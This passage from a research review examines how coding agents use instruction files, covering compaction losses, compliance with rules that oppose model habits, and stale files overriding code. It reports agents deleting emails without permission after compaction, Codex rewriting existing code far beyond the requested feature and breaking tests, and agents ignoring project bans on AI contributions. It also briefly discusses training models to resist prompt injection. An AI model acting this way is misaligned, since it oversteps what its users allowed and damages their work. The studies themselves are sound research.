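| Always loaded | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Selective | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Khatri also tested for equivalence. If Δ is the difference between two conditions' pass rates, the test treats the conditions as equivalent within a margin δ when

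−δ < the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for Δ < δ

The intervals fitted within 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These bounds are looser than they seem, because most tasks either passed every time or failed every time in every condition and so had little chance of showing an effect. Khatri estimates that the design would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57 per cent of the time, and that detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. On the four tasks that Codex sometimes passed, it passed 42 per cent of runs with either kind of file and 58 per cent with neither, a difference of only about two runs in twelve.

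For two of the three projects, the selective condition also changed both the source text and the method of delivery. Their topic files came from separate, automatically generated guides, one about 10 times as long as the project's AGENTS.md and the other about 18 times as long.

Khatri's most useful evidence is that, in the attempts that came closest to passing, the agents didn't lack a fact that AGENTS.md could have supplied. One Firebase task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. In a compiler task, the agent knew the rule it had to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri ran these two tasks another 36 times, and adding AGENTS.md never turned a failing task into a passing one.

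The files did change how the agents worked. The compiler project's AGENTS.md warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file always loaded, it ran the suite 2.4 times, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only a few tasks and isn't statistically significant, but both drops are what we would expect if the agent read the warning and acted on it.

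### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Sonnet 4.6 gained 33 points from documentation in the Next.js tests and about two in Khatri's, so the difference between the results doesn't come from the model. The tasks and the files were different. A rough way to estimate the benefit of a file is

gain ≈ share of tasks that fail for lack of a fact in the file × share of those in which the agent finds the fact and applies it correctly

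Vercel deliberately tested features that the models hadn't learned and supplied pages that explained them, so the documentation had a lot to add. Khatri's files contained build commands, coding style and notes on architecture, but the closest failures came from mistakes in reasoning and design. The files had almost nothing to add that would prevent those mistakes, so loading them reliably couldn't help. Khatri leaves open whether a file written for the task, with a fact that the agent couldn't infer, would improve correctness, but the Next.js results suggest that it can.

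The histogram case resembles the Next.js tasks if the model would otherwise write `scipy.histogram`, but most work in a scientific project doesn't involve a changed API. Adding the note will probably fix that error but have little effect on the agent's overall success rate.

An agent can also find a missing fact elsewhere. In a code change, Next.js developers describe a migration experiment in which an agent without documentation worked out the migration by reading the installed package, then successfully built the application. It scored 7 out of 7, while an agent with the bundled documentation scored 6. The developers treat the results as provisional and warn that the scoring was too lenient to show that the first agent had met every requirement.

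### Corrections from an earlier session

Because each session starts with a fresh context, users may have to repeat their corrections. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes coding agents that lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes. It cites another paper for this and gives no failure rate.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small test on a project with two login modules that exported the same function. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code indicated which. In the first session the agent recorded the decision, and in a new session the researchers asked which module to import. The agent chose the wrong module in all five runs without the record and the right one in all five runs with it. A leading model and Claude Haiku, a smaller one, gave the same result.

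The experiment shows that a stronger model can't recover a decision that exists only in a lost conversation. It doesn't measure how often this happens in real projects, because the researchers designed the project so that the code would give no clue to the decision. A library change is often easier to recover. If the agent replaced every `scipy.histogram` call in one session, the next session can at least find the new calls in the files.

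Some harnesses try to carry corrections into later sessions automatically. Anthropic says Claude Code bases its saved notes on the user's corrections and preferences, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the main notes file load at the start of a session (*Claude Code Memory*). Codex extracts information from recent sessions in the background, and Gemini CLI uses a background process to draft additions for the user to approve. Barbaste and colleagues found that Pi and Mini-SWE-Agent deliberately save no such notes.

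A notes feature also helps only if the agent uses it. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a small Gemma 4 agent could write notes for itself while working on coding tasks but almost never did. Telling the agent to add the correction to the project's main instruction file is more dependable, as long as the harness loads that file.

### What a summary leaves out

A long session can lose information before it ends. When the context is nearly full, most harnesses have a model write a summary that replaces most of the conversation, a process called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later. The model has to choose what to keep before it knows the next task, so a remark about histograms may seem unimportant while the agent is working on a login page.

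Whether information survives compaction depends on how it entered the context. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md file after compaction, so a histogram note there returns in full. Instruction files from subfolders are summarized with the rest of the conversation and reloaded when the agent next works in those folders. Claude Code restores the skills the agent opened, but it truncates long ones at a set length and drops the oldest if there are too many. Anthropic therefore advises putting the most important instructions near the top of a skill.

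Documentation that the agent opened as an ordinary file is less likely to stay in context. Claude Code rereads up to five of the session's most recently modified files, and gives only the location of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. A documentation page that came with an installed package will usually have been modified less recently than the source files the agent has just edited, so it probably won't be reread. The always-loaded instruction in a Next.js project would remain, but the agent would have to open the page again.

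A correction that the user typed into the conversation isn't saved in a file that the agent can reload. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often summaries keep such instructions. They inserted constraints into long conversations and had several systems compact the conversations. On average, 17 per cent of the constraints survived. They also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software issues, using the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No system kept more than 28.6 per cent of these constraints.

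The loss changed what agents did. In one experiment, the user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13.

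"Use `numpy.histogram`, not `scipy.histogram`" is the same kind of instruction, since it applies to later work without being the current goal. The exact rates may not apply to the leading coding agents, because most of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested used smaller open models to write the summary, in some cases with Anthropic's compaction prompt. The one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 7 and 98 per cent of constraints, depending on the material. In one set of conversations, the systems kept around 90 per cent of constraints at 10,000 tokens but far fewer at 100,000.

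Storing instructions separately from the summary largely solved the problem. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the constraints before compaction and add them to the new context, which preserved more than 90 per cent of them. Mistral Vibe similarly keeps the user's earlier messages alongside its summary.

Restoring lost information doesn't necessarily help with ordinary tasks. *One Run Is Not Enough* tested a harness that automatically put an agent's latest finding back into its context. Across 98 coding tasks, this reminder made no measurable difference, and the results ruled out a gain of more than about 6 percentage points. Even without the reminder, 19 per cent of tasks had different outcomes when run twice, so a developer who tries a reminder like this on a few tasks can easily mistake chance for an improvement.

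## Whether agents follow project instructions that oppose their habits

An instruction can stay in the context for a whole session without changing what the agent does. Counting how often agents obey the rules in an instruction file can overstate the file's effect, because an agent may obey a rule that it would have followed anyway.

Suppose a file has ten rules, and the agent would follow six of them without the file. With the file, it follows those six and two more, so its compliance score is 80 per cent. But the file could have changed the agent's behaviour on only four rules, and it did so on two.

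*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 rules from real instruction files against the changes that agents later made to the same projects, using a script for each rule that a language model had written. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8 per cent of the changes it applied to. They followed 54.4 per cent of the rules every time and never followed 37.3 per cent. The study had no comparison without the files, so many of the rules that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway. Some of the rules they never followed may only look ignored, because just 71.3 per cent of the scripts sampled in a manual check tested their rule correctly. The most common fault was to require the exact example that the rule gave.

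*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested models only on instructions that contradict conventions they learned in training. Even leading models often followed the conventions instead, a tendency the researchers call "cognitive inertia". Those instructions were artificial, but real projects have similar rules. In *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, Kearns (2026) gives the example of Kubo, a project written in the Go programming language. Go developers normally run `go build`, but Kubo's AGENTS.md has an instruction to use `make build`, which adds settings the program needs. An instruction to do something the model does not do by default is an against-prior rule.

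### How Harness-IF separates obedience from habit

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) built *Harness-IF*, a test that separately scores "against-prior" rules, which oppose an agent's habits. They wrote 642 rules, starting from a survey of instruction files in public projects. They also prepared 60 coding tasks, such as fixing a bug in a web service, each with several user messages.

Each task came with 25 to 35 rules, spread across the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files and the user's messages. Many rules were never tested because the task gave the agent no occasion to follow or break them. In all, 256 different rules received a verdict. Twelve models each attempted every task three times, making 2,160 runs.

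The researchers ran tasks on nine models without the rule in question and treated a behaviour as the default if at least five models shared it. They then labelled each rule as matching the default, opposing it or neither. For example, agents often write unrequested documentation files, so a rule against extra documentation opposes the default. Two agents wrote such a file despite the rule.

The test has two main scores:

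accuracy = rules followed ÷ rules with a pass or fail verdict

against-prior accuracy = against-prior rules followed ÷ against-prior rules with a pass or fail verdict

Both count a rule again each time it comes up in a run.

### Scores on against-prior rules

The models' overall accuracy ranged from 72.1 to 85.9 per cent. On against-prior rules, which oppose the models' habits, it ranged from 66.1 to 78.6 per cent. Every model was less accurate on these rules than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

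These gaps understate the difference between the two kinds of rule, because the overall score includes the against-prior rules. They account for 19,449 of the 37,616 verdicts, or 51.7 per cent. If that share holds for Claude Opus 4.7, its accuracy r on the remaining rules satisfies

85.9 = 0.517 × 78.6 + 0.483 × r, so r ≈ 94

Opus 4.7 therefore followed about 94 per cent of the rules that didn't oppose a default and 79 per cent of those that did. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for some other models.

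| Model | All rules (%) | Against-prior rules (%) | Other rules (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 81 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 82 |

Opus 4.7, the larger model, scores 3.4 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but the two score about the same on rules that oppose the models' habits. Nearly all of Opus 4.7's lead comes from rules that require ordinary behavior.

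The middle column is fairly encouraging on the question of documentation, because the models followed rules that opposed the usual behaviour at least two times out of three. Some of this may be coincidence, though. A behaviour counted as the default if at least five of the nine models agreed on it, so a particular model might do what an opposing rule required without being told.

The labels are also less systematic than the method suggests. Only 44 per cent of the against-prior labels are based on the runs without the rule. Another 47 per cent are based on earlier judgements by the people who compiled the library, and the origin of the rest is unknown. The weaker labels don't seem to have created the effect, because the average gap rose to 11.8 points when the researchers used only rules with observed defaults.

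Some of the gap may also come from difficulty rather than habit. Models may skip a step by default because it is laborious, and a laborious step is easier to get wrong even when a model attempts it.

### The reliability of the verdicts

Simple programs, such as text searches, decided only about 13 per cent of the verdicts on their own. A language model, GPT-5.2, took part in the other 86.8 per cent, voting three times on each. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample of 200 verdicts again. In the 116 cases where both judges gave a clear answer, they agreed 62.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

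κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance was 0.163, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 55 per cent of cases. Human reviewers agreed more often with an earlier version of the automatic scoring, in 69.0 per cent of 919 cases.

The exact percentages therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge, as does the order of models with similar scores. The gap itself is more reliable, because it also appears in the verdicts that involved no judge. There it averaged 13.1 points, compared with 5.8 in the main result, and was again positive for all twelve models. Much of the increase comes from against-prior rules making up only a fifth of the no-judge verdicts, so they lowered the overall score less. Comparing against-prior rules directly with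 the others gives a difference of about 16 points in the no-judge verdicts and 12 in the full set.

### Which source of instructions prevails

The main test spreads rules over five places but doesn't set them against each other. In a separate pilot, the researchers gave an agent a task and two conflicting style rules, each in a different place, and recorded which one it obeyed. They swapped the positions in half of the runs so that if one rule was more natural to follow, this wouldn't bias the results towards one place. The pilot had 916 runs, using four pairs of rules and nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No language model judged the results.

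The researchers estimated a strength for each source from its wins and losses, using the formula

P(A prevails over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

| Source | Strength |
|---|---|
| Project file | 0.65 |
| User's message | 0.60 |
| System prompt | 0.57 |
| Tool description | −0.53 |
| Skill description | −1.29 |

By this estimate, agents follow a project file over a skill description about 87 per cent of the time and over the user's message about 51 per cent of the time. The top three sources are too close to rank. If agents followed whatever came last in the context, the user's message would have led clearly.

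According to Kearns, the official guidance for AGENTS.md is that explicit instructions from the user override the file, and the file nearest to the code overrides those further away. In the pilot, however, the models followed the user over the project file only about half the time. A developer who asks for `numpy.histogram` in a session whose AGENTS.md still recommends `scipy.histogram` can't be sure the model will use it, although saying outright that the file is wrong might help.

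Skill descriptions rank low only in conflicts. In the main test, agents followed 78.6 per cent of the rules in skill descriptions and 79.1 per cent of those in project files. The ranking is also an average over a few artificial style conflicts, and it held for only six of the nine models individually.

### Rules against doing the task

A coding agent's strongest habit is to complete the task. Some open-source projects have rules that oppose this habit, such as a ban on AI-written contributions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on these rules and on milder ones that only add a step, such as disclosing AI use.

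Agents followed the milder rules much more often. When the prompt quoted the disclosure rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 77 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 per cent. When the prompt quoted a ban, three of the four agents never refused the task, and GPT-5.5 refused in 10 per cent of runs. No agent handed the work over to a person when the rules required it. When left to find the rules themselves, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

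A note about a changed API is closer to the disclosure rule, because the agent can follow it and still finish the work. Agents might be less likely to follow a note that required them to stop and ask before using a library.

### Obeying the file without solving more tasks

Following instructions is different from completing tasks. *OctoBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark with 7,098 checklist items, found a consistent gap between the two in eight models. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured both and found that agents could follow an instruction file without getting much better at completing tasks.

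One study used 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four agents attempted each task under three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command, and with the developers' file. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

The agents generally used the tools that the files mentioned. They used `uv`, which installs Python packages and runs Python code, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. For project-specific tools, the averages were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of this difference may come from the projects themselves, because a file that mentions `uv` usually belongs to a project set up for it. But the agents also used `uv` and project-specific tools more with instruction files than without them, so the files had an effect.

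The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 points. If the files had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. Most of the gain came from the Qwen model, the weakest of the four, and the other three gained an average of half a point. Generated files lowered the success rate slightly, again by no more than chance could explain. They did the same on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of issues from well-known projects.

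Following the instructions didn't lead to success, partly because the tests check whether the program works, and it usually works whichever tool installed its packages. An agent that switches to `uv` does what the developers want, but its score stays the same. In Vercel's Next.js tests, by contrast, the documentation contained facts the agent needed in order to pass.

The other reason is that much of what the files contain is available elsewhere in the project. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues generated instruction files and then deleted all other documentation, including example code. They left out Claude Code because of the cost. The generated files raised success by 2.7 per cent on average and did better than the developers' own files. This fits the explanation that a generated file mostly repeats existing documentation and helps only when that documentation is gone. But the evidence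 is thin, because the gain is only about 11 more solved tasks out of 414 (138 tasks for each of three agents), and the researchers give no significance test for it.

Following instructions also costs money. With an instruction file, the agents ran more tests and read more files, and generated instruction files raised the average cost by 20 to 23 per cent. Removing the section on testing from GPT-5.2's generated files cut the cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37, while the success rate went from 68.1 to 66.7 per cent, a difference well within chance.

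Files can also save work. Kearns cites a study of 124 tasks by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with AGENTS.md had a 28.64 per cent lower median running time. The files' contents probably account for some of the difference in results, since an instruction to run every test adds work and a warning about a slow test suite prevents it. The choice of tasks matters too. Khatri found that 6 of 15 tasks were moderately difficult for only one of the two agents, Claude Code and Codex, so an effect that could be detected on one agent with a given set of tasks might be missed on the other.

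### File length, position and contradictions

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested some of the advice developers get about arranging instruction files in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an audit system. Without an instruction file, the models wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions. Unlike the against-prior rules in Harness-IF, this instruction can't be followed by coincidence.

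McMillan varied one feature of the instruction files at a time.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the instruction | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
| Contradicting file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 |

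None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For length and contradiction, a further analysis favoured no effect over an effect by at least ten to one. For position and the number of files, the experiment can only rule out effects larger than about 6 points. A file of several thousand lines could still cause problems.

The result on contradictions is narrow. The second file told the agent, "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies," but didn't mention `@tracked`, so the agent could have read the audit comment as an exception to a general rule. Two files that name different functions for the same job would conflict more directly.

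The task affected compliance more than any feature of the file did. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 71.3 per cent of functions when it built an analytics page and 45.1 per cent when it reworked an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, so the project's uncommented functions may have acted as examples against the instruction, as old calls might in a migration. McMillan warns against that conclusion because the two tasks also differed in other ways.

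### Fading compliance within a session

Agents also followed the instruction less often as they wrote more code. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6 per cent. Odds are the probability p of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

A compliance rate of 90 per cent means odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Each additional function multiplies the odds by 0.944, so after one function they are 8.5, which is a rate of 89.5 per cent. After 15 functions the odds are 9 × 0.944¹⁵, or about 3.8, and the rate is 3.8 ÷ 4.8, or about 79 per cent.

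The real decline was less smooth than this. Agents omitted the comment at least once in about two thirds of the sessions, and in half of those the first omission came by the fourth function. After the first omission, they still added the comment to 55 per cent of functions, so they hadn't stopped following the rule altogether.

The decline also differed greatly between tasks. Starting from 90 per cent, the separate estimates for the three longer tasks would lead to these rates after 15 steps:

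- about 91 per cent for adding a login system, where the average trend was flat
- about 82 per cent for reworking the sidebar
- about 36 per cent for building the analytics page

Some of the pattern comes from the order in which agents write different kinds of code. In the sidebar and analytics tasks, compliance fell steeply in files for components, the reusable parts of a page, but stayed high in files for whole pages and layouts. Late in a session the agents wrote more pages and layouts, which made compliance appear to recover. McMillan hadn't planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, so a separate experiment is needed to confirm it. The direction was the same on a second, larger project and with Claude Opus 4.6.

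In 112 sessions the agent acknowledged the instruction in its output, but across those sessions it still left the comment out of 28 per cent of the functions. Failure to load the file can't explain these omissions.

Compliance with a comment marker is limited evidence of how agents treat notes about an API. The `@tracked` instruction competes only with the habit of writing no comment, whereas a note about histograms may compete with a specific old call that the model learned in training. The marker also applies to every function, while the histogram note matters only when the program needs a histogram, perhaps once in a session. Leaving out the comment doesn't affect the program, but `scipy.histogram` fails in current SciPy, and the agent can correct the call when it sees the error. Compliance with an API note could therefore be higher or lower than compliance with the marker. McMillan expects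 that the downward trend may carry over to other instructions but that the percentages will not.

### Wording on newer models

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the same marker on newer models and varied the wording of the instruction. They added one sentence to the end of the instruction files for 86 of the tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues had collected. The sentence was worded as a direct command, a command with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") or a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent complied.

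| Model | Command | With a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

This scoring is stricter than McMillan's because a session failed if even one comment was missing. An agent that includes the comment in 95 per cent of functions would pass only about 60 per cent of ten-function sessions (0.95¹⁰).

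The direct command was the safest choice for the Claude models. Du and colleagues similarly found that smaller models follow false statements more often when they are phrased as commands. Giving a reason made no difference to Opus 5, hurt Sonnet 5 and helped gpt-oss-120b, so wording that works for one model may not work for another. The two open models ran in a different harness from the Claude models, so either the models or the harness could explain their low scores.

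Each style had only one example sentence, so some of the differences may come from the wording of that sentence rather than its style. The prohibition, for instance, contains a double negative. For the histogram note, the results favour "Use `numpy.histogram` for histograms" over "If you need a histogram, use `numpy.histogram`" or "Never write a histogram without NumPy".

### Rules that disappear during compaction

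In longer sessions, compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can also weaken compliance by dropping instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas most earlier evidence on lost instructions came from smaller models. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the user's first message. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and about two were missing after ten compactions.

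The loss barely showed in the scores. Starting compaction earlier or later, which changed how often it happened, made no measurable difference to the performance of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent can reread its own files to see what it has built and what remains to be done.

The researchers also examined real conversations between users and coding agents. The summaries omitted instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A summary would therefore be more likely to keep a request for a bar chart than an instruction to use `numpy.histogram` for it.

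## When the loaded documentation is itself out of date

An agent that reliably follows its instruction file will also follow it when the file is wrong. An instruction becomes stale when a later change to the code makes it false. Suppose a team wrote "Use `scipy.histogram`" in CLAUDE.md while its project ran on an old SciPy release. The team later upgraded SciPy and moved every call to NumPy but didn't edit the file. The harness will still load the old advice at the start of every session, just as it would load a correction.

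### How often instruction files go stale

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories for references to code that no longer exists. They used a checker that researchers had built for README files. It extracts names that look like code, such as functions and file paths, and flags any that appear in the version of the project where developers first committed the instruction file but not in the current version.

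It flagged at least one reference in 82 repositories (23.0 per cent), and at least half of those had only one flagged reference. In the dagu project, for example, an instruction file mentioned the function `runDAGs`, which the developers had apparently renamed when they rewrote the user interface.

The true share could be higher or lower. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found 32 genuine cases, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear ones. But the checker also misses references that developers added in later edits, and it isn't designed to recognise outdated conventions. It compares the file only with the project's own code, so if a project still contained one `scipy.histogram` call, the checker wouldn't flag advice to use that function even after SciPy's developers had removed it. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0 per cent as a sign that such checks are feasible rather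 than as a precise rate.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had committed 73.8 per cent of AI configuration files once and never changed them. An unchanged file can still be correct, but even well-maintained projects have stale lines. The database platform Supabase moved its dashboard to React 19, a new version of a library for building web pages, but one of its skills still described the dashboard as using React 18 and advised agents to skip React 19 patterns. The maintainers corrected the skill 13 days later.

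Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated lines. Finding those lines is difficult, even for a model. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit a repository of personal records and scripts that contained 47 known stale statements. A single audit found about half of them on average, and three audits together found 64 per cent. The model found 80 per cent of the errors that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had planted, so tests with artificial errors may overstate how thorough such audits are. In nine audits in total, three models never found twelve of the real stale statements.

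Correcting an outdated CLAUDE.md may not help a session that is already running. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't reread the file at every turn, so an edit takes effect in the next session unless the user triggers compaction or opens the file through the `/memory` command.

### Projects where the file and the code disagree

To find out which source agents follow, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and an instruction file that contradicted the code. In one project, the instructions were to report messages with `print`, but every existing module used `logging`, Python's standard tool for recording what a program does. They asked the agent to add a feature, describing what the feature should do without mentioning conventions.

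Each feature required four or five choices between two conventions. There were 16 kinds of choice, including how to store amounts of money and how to handle file paths. For every kind, the conventions in the file and the code were swapped in some projects. For example, the file specified `print` and the code used `logging` in some projects, and the reverse was true in others. Without the swap, a model's preference for `logging` could have looked like a tendency to follow the file or the code.

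Xu and Wu tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project twice with no guidance on resolving the conflict and twice with an added sentence that gave the code precedence, for a total of 320 runs. A script compared the new code with the two conventions, and Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether each final reply mentioned a conflict.

Without the added sentence, 90.1 per cent of the choices (649 of 720) matched the stale file and 4.2 per cent matched the code. Both agents mostly followed the file, but they treated the existing code differently.

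Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2 per cent of its choices in those runs matched the file. One reply listed four modules that "still use logging" and other conventions that "go against CLAUDE.md". The word "still" suggests that the agent treated the code as outdated.

Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. When Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a class called `Column` with plain text constants, as the file required, and the tests could no longer import the class.

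The agents' preference for the file may be reasonable. Xu and Wu created the conflicts and decided that the file was the outdated source. An agent could see the same evidence in a project whose team had just adopted `print` and hadn't converted the old modules yet, and there it would be correct to follow the file. Rewriting nine files when asked to add one feature is harder to defend, whether or not the file is outdated.

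### One sentence that gives the code precedence

The added sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code conflicted, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. Xu and Wu put it in the user-level instruction file, which the harness loads for every project on that user's computer. They left the project's stale file unchanged.

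| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices matching the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported a conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
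| Runs that rewrote existing code, with the sentence | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. The share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4 to 100 per cent, because every failure without the sentence had come from a Codex rewrite. A user can add the sentence once without knowing which lines in which projects are stale, and the team can then see from the agent's reports what to correct.

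The sentence could do harm when the documentation is correct and the code is outdated, a case Xu and Wu didn't test. Library migrations often start this way. If a developer adds a correct note about `numpy.histogram` to a project with twenty `scipy.histogram` calls, the note conflicts with the existing code, and an agent that obeyed the sentence would write another `scipy.histogram` call. A developer who uses the sentence would need to add an exception for library migrations.

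Xu and Wu suggest distinguishing instructions from descriptions, which would avoid a blanket rule. "Run the tests before you commit" is an instruction, so nothing in the code can make it false. "We use print for progress messages" describes the project, and a model can check it against the code. They propose training models to make that check. But developers often write descriptions as commands. "Use `print()` for progress messages" might record an old habit or announce a new policy, and the wording doesn't show which.

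### A stale standard compared with no standard

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had earlier found the same preference for written rules and measured how much harm a wrong rule does. They wrote a coding standard with ten rules and a set of existing modules for agents to learn from. In 39 trials, the modules contradicted either four or all ten of the rules. The agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted.

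In some of these trials the standard called for good practice and the code showed bad practice, so an agent with sensible habits would have followed the standard anyway. The researchers therefore reversed the two, and the agents followed the standard even though it made their code worse. They stored money as floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, although the existing modules used whole cents.

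The researchers then compared a good standard, a bad one and no standard. The existing code showed the better practice each time. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

| Standard | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

The 3,385 decisions are less evidence than they seem, because decisions within a trial aren't independent. But the result was the same in all ten trials with the good standard and in all ten with the bad one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

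Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. Correcting it is better still, since agents with only the code to go by chose the better form a third of the time. That is surprisingly low, given that the code demonstrated the right convention. Xu and Wu's agents matched the code far more often once instructed to, which suggests that agents can copy a project's conventions but don't reliably look for them. The two studies used different models and tasks, though, so the comparison is rough.

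### Why the file might outrank the code

Xu and Wu attribute this to the different ways the instruction files and the project's code reach the model. Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message just after the system prompt and introduces it with the statement that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without that emphasis. The project's code enters the context only as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

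To defend against prompt injection, developers train models to give system and user instructions priority over text in tool output, such as text planted in a web page or a file. Xu and Wu argue that the same training gives a stale line in CLAUDE.md priority over the code it once described. In the pilot for Harness-IF, rules in project files prevailed over rules in tool descriptions, which is consistent with their argument.

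OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains such a ranking. Tool output has no authority by default, and a model should treat any instructions in it as information. But the ranking doesn't clearly require a model to obey a stale line, because OpenAI excludes instructions that the model suspects are mistaken. A module that uses `logging` is also evidence about the project rather than an instruction, and a model could use it to conclude that the line about `print` is out of date.

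Xu and Wu predicted from their account that agents would follow the stale file even after noticing the conflict, and that the added sentence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held, although the evidence for the first comes mainly from Claude Code, because Codex rarely mentioned a conflict. The stale file's wording and position in the context were the same with and without the sentence, so the experiment is strong evidence that the sentence caused the change.

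It is much weaker evidence for the explanation, because an explicit instruction to follow the code would probably work whatever reason agents had for preferring the file. They might prefer it because its lines are commands, because a written rule is clearer than a pattern in code, or because they read it before the code.

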